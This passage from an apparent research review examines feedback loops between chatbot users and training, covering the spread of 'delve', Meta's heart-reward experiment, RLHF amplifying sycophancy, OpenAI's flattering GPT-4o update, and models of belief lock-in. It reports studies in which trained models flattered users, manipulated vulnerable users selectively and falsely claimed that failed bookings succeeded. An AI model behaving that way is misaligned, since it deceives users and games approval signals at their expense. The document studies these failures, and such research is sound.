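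To check that this wasn't just a change in who was using the site, they repeated the analysis within the most active 1% of users. All six tests pointed towards less diversity after a switch, but only two were statistically significant, and the test using their main measure was not. The six tests also drew on the same users, so they aren't six independent pieces of evidence.

Even a clear result wouldn't establish the cause. A new version may give shorter answers, refuse different requests or be better at code, and any of these could change what people write to it. The loop would be the cause only if the change happened because OpenAI had trained the new version on what earlier users wrote, and the WildChat data can't show that. In a result that points the other way, Zhu and colleagues found that when 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again, as if they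 were starting afresh. More varied phrasing doesn't necessarily mean more varied ideas, but the result does show that a new model can break people's habits.

WildChat is also a poor guide to ordinary users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that even among its occasional users, 22% of conversations were for creative writing and 15% for programming, compared with 4% and 5% among occasional Copilot users. Karnam and colleagues found that about 95% of users in a later, larger release of WildChat had just one conversation, so measuring a trend in such data mostly means comparing different people. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage, and it is too weak to show that the loop is narrowing what people think about.

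### Chatbot words in human speech

Changes in vocabulary are easier to trace, because early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies" unusually often, and these words then spread rapidly in writing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate, based on unusual word frequencies, that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. Another estimate is that language models may have substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences. These figures measure how much people use the tool. They don't show whether people's own vocabulary has changed, because a scientist can publish a model's sentence containing "delve" without adopting the word.

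Speech is a better test, because nobody can paste a word into a live conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts, and they have since extended their data to April 2026. They used software to exclude scripted episodes, which left 737,083 hours of talk. For each chatbot word, they built a comparison from words that ChatGPT doesn't favour but whose use had followed a similar trend before its release. They used this comparison to estimate how often speakers would have used the chatbot word without ChatGPT.

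Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more than expected from the comparison. The increase was around 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was no increase in sport. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common in speech, though the researchers could be confident of the increase for only 13 of them. When they repeated the analysis with false release dates before ChatGPT existed, the rise disappeared.

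They also ran an experiment, unlike the studies of beliefs and ideas in chat logs. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people played with a chatbot that secretly favoured one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. This shows that chatbots can influence which words people use, at least for a few minutes. People also pick up words from one another this way, so the experiment doesn't show that chatbots have any special influence.

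*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found that AI-associated words had become more common in unscripted speech, but the increase was moderate and much weaker than in writing. It suggests that chatbots may partly be amplifying words that were already becoming more common. It says researchers would have to follow individual speakers for years and record how much AI-written language each encountered to settle the question. Podcast recordings don't show who uses ChatGPT, and some speakers may have picked up "delve" from a colleague or an article. That would fit niche construction theory's prediction that AI use also changes people who don't use AI.

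"Delve" also came close to completing the user-training loop. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites research that traces the overused words to training on human feedback, so the people who compared answers probably helped cause ChatGPT's overuse of "delve". The public then picked up the word from ChatGPT, and developers can collect the public's speech and writing to train later models. But the word's use stopped growing. Journalists and social media users began mocking "delve" as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models used it much less. By early 2026, science and technology podcasters were saying it about 15% less than the comparison predicted. "Showcase", "boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less ridicule, were still above their expected levels.

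## What training on user reactions rewards

The people who compared answers for OpenAI probably helped to make ChatGPT say "delve" so often, though there is no sign that anyone intended it. They happened to favour answers containing the word, and training rewarded it. Saying that developers trained a system to "want" something can mean simply that training rewarded a kind of behaviour, so the system now produces more of it, without implying anything about the system's feelings.

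If training rewards whatever users react well to, then what training rewards can change as users change. The size of this effect depends on which reactions are used in training, and companies have disclosed only part of that.

### Which reactions reach a model

Some reactions are deliberate, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a choice between two answers. Others are by-products of use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions whether someone continues the conversation, how pleased their next message sounds and whether they return the next day.

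A developer can use such reactions as a reward during training. It can also use them to choose between finished models, by giving a new model to a small group of users and releasing it if they prefer it to the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company has trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that before a release it compares models on ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Continued use can therefore affect which model people get even if no training run rewards it.

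An assistant can also adapt to one person without training, by keeping a memory of earlier conversations. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that by the five-hundredth exchange, a person is talking to a meaningfully different chatbot than at the tenth, because their behaviour has helped to shape it. They offer a framework but no data. The nurse's memory file would affect only her assistant, whereas training on her reactions could change the assistant for everyone.

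### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues at Meta tested the whole loop from users' reactions to a new model and back to users. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to an answer. The researchers chose hearts as a training signal partly because they were easy to interpret and partly because they correlated with continued use. New users whose first-day heart ratio was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. The choice of hearts shows that a company may select its training signal partly to keep users. The correlation doesn't show that earning hearts keeps them, because people who like a chatbot will both praise it and come back.

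Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which answers would get one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving these predictions a different weight in each version's reward. The rewards for all three also included helpfulness and safety, as judged by models trained on experts' choices. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions.

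| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

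The chatbot also began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving, because training on a reaction rewards anything that tends to accompany it. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. One user who typed gibberish received a string of farewells. These farewells helped neither users nor Meta, which wants people to keep talking.

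The model that predicted hearts also had faults that were harder to see. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it gave justified refusals lower scores because users seldom reward a refusal. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to correct for those lower scores.

### How training strengthens a mild preference

Training can make a model flatter people more often than the raters' own preferences would suggest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens.

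Suppose the nurse states a false belief about a drug. Before training on human choices, the model agrees with her 30% of the time and corrects her 70% of the time. Raters slightly favour agreement, choosing it in 62% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 0.5 between the preference model's scores. If all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections get another, then in an idealised version of the training:

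new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(strength × gap)

"Strength" is how hard the developers push the model towards high scores. Before training, the odds that the model agrees are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. At a strength of 2, training multiplies those odds by e, about 2.72, and the model agrees 54% of the time. At a strength of 4, with the same rater tastes, it agrees 76% of the time.

Real answers vary in their scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for a given false belief, agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average score than corrections, with extra weight given to very high scores. A few agreeing answers with extreme scores can therefore increase agreement under strong training, even if corrections have the higher ordinary average. A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs before training is harder to train to flatter users. If the model had agreed with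 the nurse only 1% of the time, a training strength of 2 would have raised this to just 2.7%.

In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose penalising agreement just enough to stop flattery from rising above its original level. Because they define flattery as agreement with a false belief, applying the penalty presumably requires knowing when the user is wrong, which is easier to establish when the question is about a drug dose than when it is about an argument with a teenager.

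Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained versions of a small open model on ratings that 1,500 people had given to various language models' answers in 2023. Two years after the original study, they invited the participants back. The 530 who returned, from 52 countries, preferred the trained versions to the original model in blind conversations. The trained versions were also wordier and more flattering, and they did more to build a relationship with the user.

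Tailoring a model to each person's own ratings added little to training on everyone's ratings combined. This suggests that many people's ratings push a model in similar directions, which is necessary for a change in users to show up in the combined ratings. The study also recorded participants' AI use and stated preferences at both times. Kirk and colleagues have released the data, so other researchers could check whether the people whose AI use grew most also changed most in what they want from an assistant.

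### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

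Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI sided with the users and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

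This is strong evidence that OpenAI has used ratings from ordinary users to train a major commercial chatbot. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the flattery, because several things changed at once and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI also hasn't published how much weight the ratings had. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that OpenAI released first, says the company teaches its models using signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, as if this were normal practice. The later account calls the reward in the April update "additional". Ratings may therefore have influenced earlier models in some other way.

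The reversal took only days, which supports the idea that users can correct a system as well as make it worse. But this flattery was blatant, and users and testers might have got used to it if it had grown a little with each update for two years.

OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Its release tests had not kept up with that change. OpenAI doesn't say whether the increase came from new users or from existing users who had grown more willing to confide.

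### Harm that users don't notice

People can mark down an answer only if they notice something wrong with it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average approval to Claude conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether the risk was to people's beliefs, their value judgements or their actions.

Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which someone seemed to have adopted a false belief still got more approval than average. Approval was well below average when someone seemed to have acted against their values or made a judgement that wasn't really theirs. People in those conversations often expressed regret, but most people who had adopted a false belief did not. Training on such ratings would therefore discourage mistakes that users recognise, but it might encourage mistakes they don't notice.

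These ratings have two weaknesses as evidence. People rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up might have been for a useful letter rather than the flattery that came with it. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. *Position* (2026) suggests one way help and flattery could become mixed up: when raters reward affirmation, models learn to treat sympathy for a person as a reason to endorse their beliefs.

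Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would correct the problem. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, such as requests to be told what to do, and generated 32 answers to each. They then had the preference model pick the best answer from larger and larger groups of these answers. As the groups grew, disempowering answers should have become rarer among its picks if the model penalised them, or more common if it favoured them.

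The preference model neither reliably penalised disempowering answers nor favoured them as clearly as users' ratings would suggest. Something in its training, perhaps the instructions to raters or the mix of examples, seems to have offset users' preference for such answers without reversing it. The AI model that classified the answers sometimes labelled them differently despite no apparent difference between them, so Sharma and colleagues caution that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured.

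### When a system can change the person who scores it

If an assistant's answers can change the user preferences that training is meant to discover, the system can score well by making people easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem mathematically.

Researchers usually model a system that learns from rewards as a Markov decision process, which has one fixed rule for scoring what happens. Carroll and colleagues let the scoring rule depend on the person's state of mind, which includes their beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences. Their version has five parts:

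- *S*, the possible situations.
- *Θ*, the states of mind that the person could be in.
- *A*, the actions that the system can take.
- *T*, the chance that an action in a given situation and state of mind leads to each possible next situation and state of mind.
- *R*, a set of scoring rules, one for each state of mind.

Suppose the nurse asks about her son on two evenings, and each time the assistant can be frank or flattering. As she is now, she would give a frank answer 5 points and a flattering one 3. Frank answers don't change her, but a single flattering answer does, and from then on she would give a flattering answer 9 points and a frank one 2. The table adds up her scores for both evenings in three ways.

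| First evening, then second | Scored by her preferences at the time | Scored by her original preferences | Scored by her preferences at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, frank | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Frank, flattering | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Flattering, frank | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| Flattering, flattering | 3 + 9 = 12 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

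If she rates each answer when she gets it, flattering her twice earns the assistant 12 points, compared with 10 for being frank twice. The first flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one would, but the next evening's scores 4 points higher. For the system to learn to flatter her, training only has to sample both approaches often enough and reinforce the one with the higher total. Nobody has to tell the system to change her, and it needs no concept of a preference.

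Using her original preferences removes the reward for flattery in this case, but it would also hold her to those preferences if she later changed her mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Using original preferences can even reward a system for changing someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that acts on his original preference would help him become a poet, and he would then wish it had not helped.

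People are often better judges of an experience once it is over, which is a reason to score the system by their final preferences. But this method gives the system the most to gain from changing someone, and in this example flattering her twice scores 18. Carroll and colleagues think that standard training on human choices resembles this method. A rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or charmed them.

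Developers could instead train the assistant to consider only one evening at a time. It would then be frank with the nurse, because 5 is more than 3. A short horizon rules out influence that is rewarded only later, but still allows influence that is rewarded at once. Sensational headlines, for instance, get clicks today but erode readers' trust in a website over the following months, so a system that looks further ahead has more reason to avoid them. Flattery can also be rewarded at once, as it was in the quarrel experiments, where people rated the flattering chatbot more highly.

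Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which version of a person's preferences should count, and find a serious fault in each. One uses the preferences the person would have had without the system. Someone would have to estimate those, and an AI tutor could get no credit for giving a student an interest they would never otherwise have had. Another allows only actions that every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. In some of their examples, only doing nothing passes this test.

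The examples are deliberately simple, and their numbers, like the nurse's, are invented. They prove that the problem can arise but don't show that it is common. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system's designers know exactly what each version of the person wants. Even with that knowledge, the designers would have to decide which changes in a person are legitimate, so measuring people's preferences better would not be enough.

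### Training on simulated approval

Training a model on vulnerable people to find out how far it might go to win their approval would be unethical, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Other language models played people who asked for emotional support, advice, political opinions or help with a booking, and then approved or disapproved of the answers. The researchers repeatedly trained small open models on these reactions.

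The models had ordinary safety training and at first behaved acceptably in almost all cases. After a few rounds of training on user reactions, they encouraged users' harmful plans, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded and agreed with extreme political views. When only 2% of users in the emotional-support setting rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to recognise those users from clues about their character and still behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change.

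Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Having another AI model remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of booking instead.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so these results show what training can do with such feedback, not how often real people give it. Kirk and colleagues found another limit of simulated users when they repeated their own experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real people did, but they predicted individual judgements poorly, raised different subjects and behaved differently over the course of a conversation.

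The later studies with real people found milder effects, such as flattery, excess cheerfulness and needless goodbyes. Those models had not learned from feedback designed to reward harm, and Meta's had separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. But both studies mainly reported averages, which could easily miss behaviour aimed at one user in fifty.

### Raters who use AI themselves

Paid raters should be harder to manipulate than users because they follow instructions and usually judge conversations about somebody else's life. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model generally knows nothing about the rater who will judge it, so it can't tailor its answers to that person's weaknesses. But it can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead raters about factual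 and coding questions.

Many raters probably use AI assistants themselves. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid online workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that between 33% and 46% of them used a language model. The study was small, and its workers were writing summaries rather than comparing answers. Some participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also used AI when told not to. Neither finding shows how many raters ask another chatbot which answer is better.

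A rater who consulted another chatbot would pass on its preferences as their own. If both systems came from the same company, the old model would help grade its successor, completing the feedback loop without any lasting change in the rater. Raters who decide alone might still have absorbed preferences from the assistant they use at home, as people absorbed a program's bias in Glickman and Sharot's experiments.

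AI help could also make raters better at judging answers. An assistant might find an error that a rater comparing two long programs would miss, or help the rater see through a persuasive wrong answer. It would help least where it shared the faults of the model being rated. Researchers could measure the overall effect by having one group of raters judge answers with an assistant and another judge the same answers without one, then comparing copies of a model trained on each group's choices.

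### Rewards that don't come from users

User approval is only one of the things developers reward. OpenAI says it also rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its written principles. If these other signals make up most of the reward, a change in users' tastes will have less effect on the next model.

The loop is weakest where software can check the answer. A program passes or fails its tests no matter how charming the explanation is. Shapira and colleagues note that if a reward based on these checks favours wrong answers, the checking software is at fault and can be fixed. But a preference model that favours flattery may accurately reflect what raters chose.

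But automatic checks mostly cover subjects where the assistant poses little risk to people's judgement. In the Claude records, disempowerment potential was far rarer in conversations about software than in conversations about relationships. No program can automatically test advice about a silent teenager, so developers have to rely on human judgement or on a model that imitates it.

A company's written principles can forbid flattery even if users enjoy it, but a principle affects training only as far as some signal measures whether the model follows it. OpenAI's principles already discouraged flattery in April 2025, but they did not prevent the update.

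Feedback from AI models has a similar limitation. A model that grades answers may itself have learned from human choices, and it can keep applying those earlier preferences after users have changed. That would give earlier users more influence and today's users less. The grader may also be easy to fool in its own way, as the filter in the booking experiment was.

How much all this weakens the loop depends on how heavily training weights each signal in each subject. Meta's researchers published the weights they used in their experiment, but OpenAI lists its signals without their weights, so outsiders can't tell how much users' approval counts when the nurse asks about her son.

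## Mathematical models of users and models changing together

Some researchers study the user-training loop with mathematical models because following it through many rounds would take years and the companies that run chatbots hold most of the data.

A mathematical model can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce an outcome, but not that the outcome will happen, because the assumptions may be wrong. *Social Physics* (Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the economist Thomas Schelling's model, in which people who only mildly prefer neighbours like themselves end up in sharply segregated districts. Real segregation also comes from discrimination, zoning and differences in wealth, and the model can't show how much each contributes.

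### How a group becomes certain of something false

Qiu and colleagues imagine a group trying to estimate one fixed number, such as how far a drug lowers blood pressure. The group's *N* members are one AI and *N* − 1 users. In every round, each member takes a new measurement with some random error. A member's private estimate is the average of its own measurements. Its combined estimate also includes what it has heard from others, and it shares only this estimate. Users talk to the AI but not to one another.

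Members also state how confident they are. If one measurement is worth one unit of confidence, a private estimate after *t* rounds is worth *t* units. The AI multiplies each user's stated confidence by *a*, its trust in users, and each user multiplies the AI's by *b*. Trust of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and trust of 0.1 means counting it for a tenth as much. Everyone then adds up what they have:

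user's confidence in round *t* + 1 = (*t* + 1) + *b* × (AI's confidence in round *t*)

AI's confidence in round *t* + 1 = (*t* + 1) + (*N* − 1) × *a* × (a user's confidence in round *t*)

Putting the second line into the first shows what happens to a user over two rounds:

user's confidence in round *t* + 2 = (*t* + 2) + *b*(*t* + 1) + (*N* − 1)*ab* × (user's confidence in round *t*)

The first two terms come from real measurements and grow by the same amount each round. The last term is the user's earlier confidence, fed back through the AI. If (*N* − 1)*ab* is less than 1, this returned confidence shrinks with each pass and the measurement terms keep up with it. If it is more than 1, the returned confidence grows exponentially and soon far exceeds them.

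Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's combined estimate settles on the truth if (*N* − 1)*ab* is at most 1. Above 1, the probability that it does so is zero. (The printed theorem has the symbol for the private estimate here. That must be a slip, because the average of a member's own independent measurements always approaches the truth. The proof deals with the combined estimate.)

With 101 members, trust of 0.1 in both directions gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. Trust of 0.11 gives 1.21, so the echo grows by 21% every two rounds. After 100 rounds, the whole group has taken 10,100 measurements, but each user is as confident as if there had been more than 800,000.

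The cause is double counting. Suppose the nurse tells her assistant that a drug makes patients dizzy. The assistant learns a little from her and later tells her that the drug can cause dizziness. She takes this for a second opinion and becomes more certain, and the assistant then learns from her greater certainty, even though neither has any new evidence from patients.

Double counting also gives more weight to what the group learned first. With trust of 0.11, measurements from the first 50 rounds permanently carry about 95% of the weight in everyone's combined estimate. A measurement in round 1,000 has almost no influence, even though it is as accurate as one in round 1.

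In this theorem, however, "false" means only that the group doesn't settle on exactly the right number. In the example with trust of 0.11, the final error is typically about 3% of the error in a single measurement, because the random errors of 100 users largely cancel out. For the group to lock in a serious mistake, many users would have to start out wrong in the same direction. That happens often enough in real life, for instance when they have all heard the same rumour, but the model assumes independent errors. The model does show that the group becomes so overconfident that it would hardly notice if the manufacturer changed the drug.

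Qiu and colleagues extend the result to users whose trust differs from person to person and changes slowly. The outcome then depends on a sum over all users of the AI's trust in each user multiplied by that user's trust in the AI. Five people with trust of 0.5 in both directions together contribute 1.25, slightly more than the hundred cautious users above.

### A hundred simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with opinions in ordinary language. They had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority had no knowledge of its own about the topic and based its opinion on the group's. In each round, the simulated people were shown its opinion and restated theirs in under ten words. Another model placed every statement on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

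The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. The agents began divided, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds had gathered around 0.9. They also ended up close together near one extreme on the other three topics. In one exchange, an agent first blamed Ginsburg's pride, but after the authority praised her resilience, the agent said that her resilience justified staying.

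The instructions probably produced much of this. They told the agents that the authority had expertise, forbade them to call the issue complex and required an unambiguous stance, all of which discouraged them from staying near the middle. The agents were also copies of one model, so they may have shared a leaning that real people wouldn't. Qiu and colleagues found that how readily agents hedged varied with the language model.

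The simulation also didn't test the most important part of lock-in, that contrary evidence no longer shifts a belief, because the agents heard opinions but never received new facts. Qiu and colleagues list this among the things they would like to add.

### When tastes follow what is on offer

Much of what people want from an assistant is a matter of taste. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a feedback loop between users' tastes and a system's training. The system offers users several outputs, they pick one, and the developer retrains the system on the picks. Meanwhile, the users' tastes drift towards what the system now produces.

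The first rule describes retraining:

new share of an option = (1 − *η*) × its share of the reference data + *η* × its old share × boost

Here *η* is the fraction of training data that consists of users' picks. The rest is reference data, a fixed collection that the loop doesn't change. The boost measures how much users favour the option. When they choose from a very large number of candidates, it is:

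boost = e^(*τ* × liking for the option) / average of e^(*τ* × liking) over current outputs

Liking is how well the option's features match users' tastes, and *τ* is the sharpness of choice, meaning how reliably people pick what they like best. The second rule describes the drift:

new tastes = (1 − *β*) × old tastes + *β* × average features of the new outputs

Suppose an assistant can answer personal questions warmly or briskly, and 55% of its answers are warm. Users can tell the styles apart but don't yet prefer either. Let *τ* be 1 and *β* be 0.5, and suppose the developer trains only on users' choices, so *η* is 1.

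At the first retraining, users have no preference, so 55% of their picks are warm and the share stays at 0.550. But they have now seen more warm answers than brisk ones, and half of that difference passes into their tastes, so they prefer warm answers by 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.05. At the second retraining, the odds of a warm answer become (0.55 / 0.45) × e^0.05, or about 1.285, which raises the share to 0.562. The preference for warm answers then grows to about 0.087, and the third retraining raises the share to 0.584.

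| Retrainings | Warm answers, trained only on picks | Warm answers, half the data an even reference set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 51.6% |
| 3 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| 5 | 65.6% | 50.7% |
| 10 | 94.8% | 50.3% |

Without drift, the indifferent users would have stayed indifferent and the share of warm answers would have remained at 55%. Drift lets warm answers take over only because they started with a small lead. If 45% of the answers had been warm at the start, brisk answers would have taken over instead. In either case, users asked at the end would truthfully say that they preferred the winning style.

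Wei and colleagues prove that when a system trains only on what users pick, any option with distinct features will take over permanently if it starts with a large enough lead in both the system's outputs and users' tastes. They call this "winner lock-in".

### Adding data that the loop has not changed

The last column of the table shows the remedy, reference data, which pulls the system back towards the same mixture at every retraining. In this example, an evenly split reference set that makes up at least a third of the training data brings the assistant back to 50% from any starting point. With less than that, either style can hold a lasting majority.

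Wei and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough reference data, the system and its users always reach a single stable outcome, wherever they began. Because the proof has to cover the worst possible case, it requires a very large share of reference data. When *τ* is 1, it guarantees a single outcome only if picks make up less than about 0.3% of the training data. The example above needs far less reference data.

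They also tested the idea on a real image generator that could draw ten kinds of thing, including aeroplanes, cats and frogs, using a formula in place of users. When the formula favoured aeroplanes and the researchers trained the generator only on the images it selected, aeroplanes went from about 10% of the images to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the formula favoured cats, cats came to dominate. With 90% reference data, all ten kinds stayed near their original shares in both cases.

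This shows that reference data can work well beyond the conditions of the proof. At the sharpness of 5 used here, the proof holds only with about one pick or fewer for every ten billion training examples. The experiment is a poor test of changing tastes, though, because fixed tastes would have produced much the same takeover. The simulated users already wanted aeroplanes or cats at the start, and their tastes moved by just 1% of the remaining distance each round.

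A single stable outcome isn't necessarily a good one, because whoever chooses the reference data largely chooses the outcome. Wei and colleagues used this in another run, where they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the images. All four fell short of 8% when an evenly split reference set made up half of the data. A set weighted towards those four met the target while making up only a third of the data, but it cost slightly more because pictures of the rarer things were more expensive to collect.

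For a chatbot, reference data might be writing from before 2022, or ratings from people who don't use assistants. Old writing goes out of date, and there are fewer non-users every year. Fixed reference data would also hold back changes that users had good reasons to make. The same problem arises in Carroll and colleagues' work on changeable reward functions when a system is scored by people's original preferences.

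Reference data works here because it remains a fixed proportion of the total. In Qiu and colleagues' model, users also receive a steady amount of outside evidence each round, but their confidence grows exponentially, so that evidence makes up a shrinking share of what they believe.

### If users knew about the loop

The nurse counts her own opinion twice because she doesn't know that her assistant's opinion came partly from her. If she knew exactly how much came from her, she could subtract it, but real users could at most know that some of an assistant's opinion came from them.

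General awareness may not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated perfectly rational users discussing a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, for 100 rounds. In each round, the user stated a view and the chatbot reported one of two pieces of evidence. An impartial chatbot picked one at random, while a flattering one reported whatever best supported the user's latest statement, even if that meant making up evidence.

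Users almost never became 99% sure of the wrong answer when the chatbot was impartial, but half of them did when it always flattered them. Even flattery in one reply out of ten made the error significantly more common. Restricting the chatbot to true statements only partly helped, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Telling users that it might flatter them also only partly helped, even though they worked out from its answers how much it was doing so. Chandra and colleagues compare the chatbot to a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather and present. A judge who fully understands the prosecutor's strategy will still convict more people than if the evidence were impartial.

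The simulated users had no source of information except the chatbot, and the chatbot's training never changed. The result therefore applies to a single conversation, not to the full feedback loop between users and training, but it is evidence against the idea that a warning label would be enough.

The same simulations also suggest that, in the long run, flattery aimed at each person would preserve disagreement and harden it. Some simulated users became certain of the truth and others of the opposite, depending partly on which view they happened to express first. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, people likewise became surer of a guess when they saw examples chosen to fit it. Qiu and colleagues instead predict that everyone will converge, because their AI combines all its users' opinions and gives everyone the same answer. Real assistants partly flatter each user and partly give everyone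 the same answer, and neither model shows which effect is stronger.

The AI could also do the subtracting. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models sets of reports, some containing new observations and others only repeating earlier ones. The text identified which were which. After ordinary training on the task, eight repetitions shifted the models' estimates enough to turn 50% into about 73%. When Huang and colleagues also trained the models to ignore repetition, the shift was only enough to turn 50% into 52 or 53%, and the models still responded to new observations about as well as before.

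This result is promising, but Huang and colleagues don't address how to find out where a claim came from. A nurse who posts online about dizziness, for example, doesn't mention that an assistant gave her the idea.

### Does trust fall as the group grows?

Qiu and colleagues call their condition relatively weak because, with 101 members, trust between the AI and each user only has to be slightly above 0.1 in each direction. With a million users, just over 0.001 would be enough. But this assumes that the AI's trust in each user stays the same as more people join. They acknowledge in a footnote that this assumption may not hold, since a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a private conversation with five friends.

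If the AI instead divides a fixed total amount of trust, *A*, among its users, then *a* = *A* / (*N* − 1). The product (*N* − 1)*ab* becomes *Ab*, which doesn't depend on the number of users. With *A* = 1 and *b* = 0.9, the product is 0.9, and the group finds the truth whatever its size.

For one person and a chatbot that learns only from that person, *N* is 2, so lock-in requires *ab* to be more than 1. At least one of them would have to give the other's view more weight than its own. Qiu and colleagues correctly note that personalised assistants would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, but in their model lock-in is much harder in a small one.

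It isn't obvious which assumption fits real training. An AI that treated its users' opinions as independent evidence should become more confident as more users agreed, whereas one that reproduced the average opinion in its data would give each person less weight as the number of people grew.

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model people who repeatedly replace their beliefs with a weighted average of what their contacts and an AI believe. The AI also repeatedly replaces its beliefs with a weighted average of people's beliefs. The weights always add up to 1, and the model has no confidence levels that could grow without limit. Everyone ends up agreeing, with or without the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues ask how far this shared belief is from the average of what people knew at the start, which is the best estimate the group could have made.

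In one model, people belong to a majority or a minority and mostly listen to their own group. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, so it holds two-thirds of the information. If the AI's training gives the majority more than 80% of the weight, the population always ends up further from the best estimate than it would have without AI, and greater segregation makes this worse. Favouring the minority helps only at intermediate levels of segregation.

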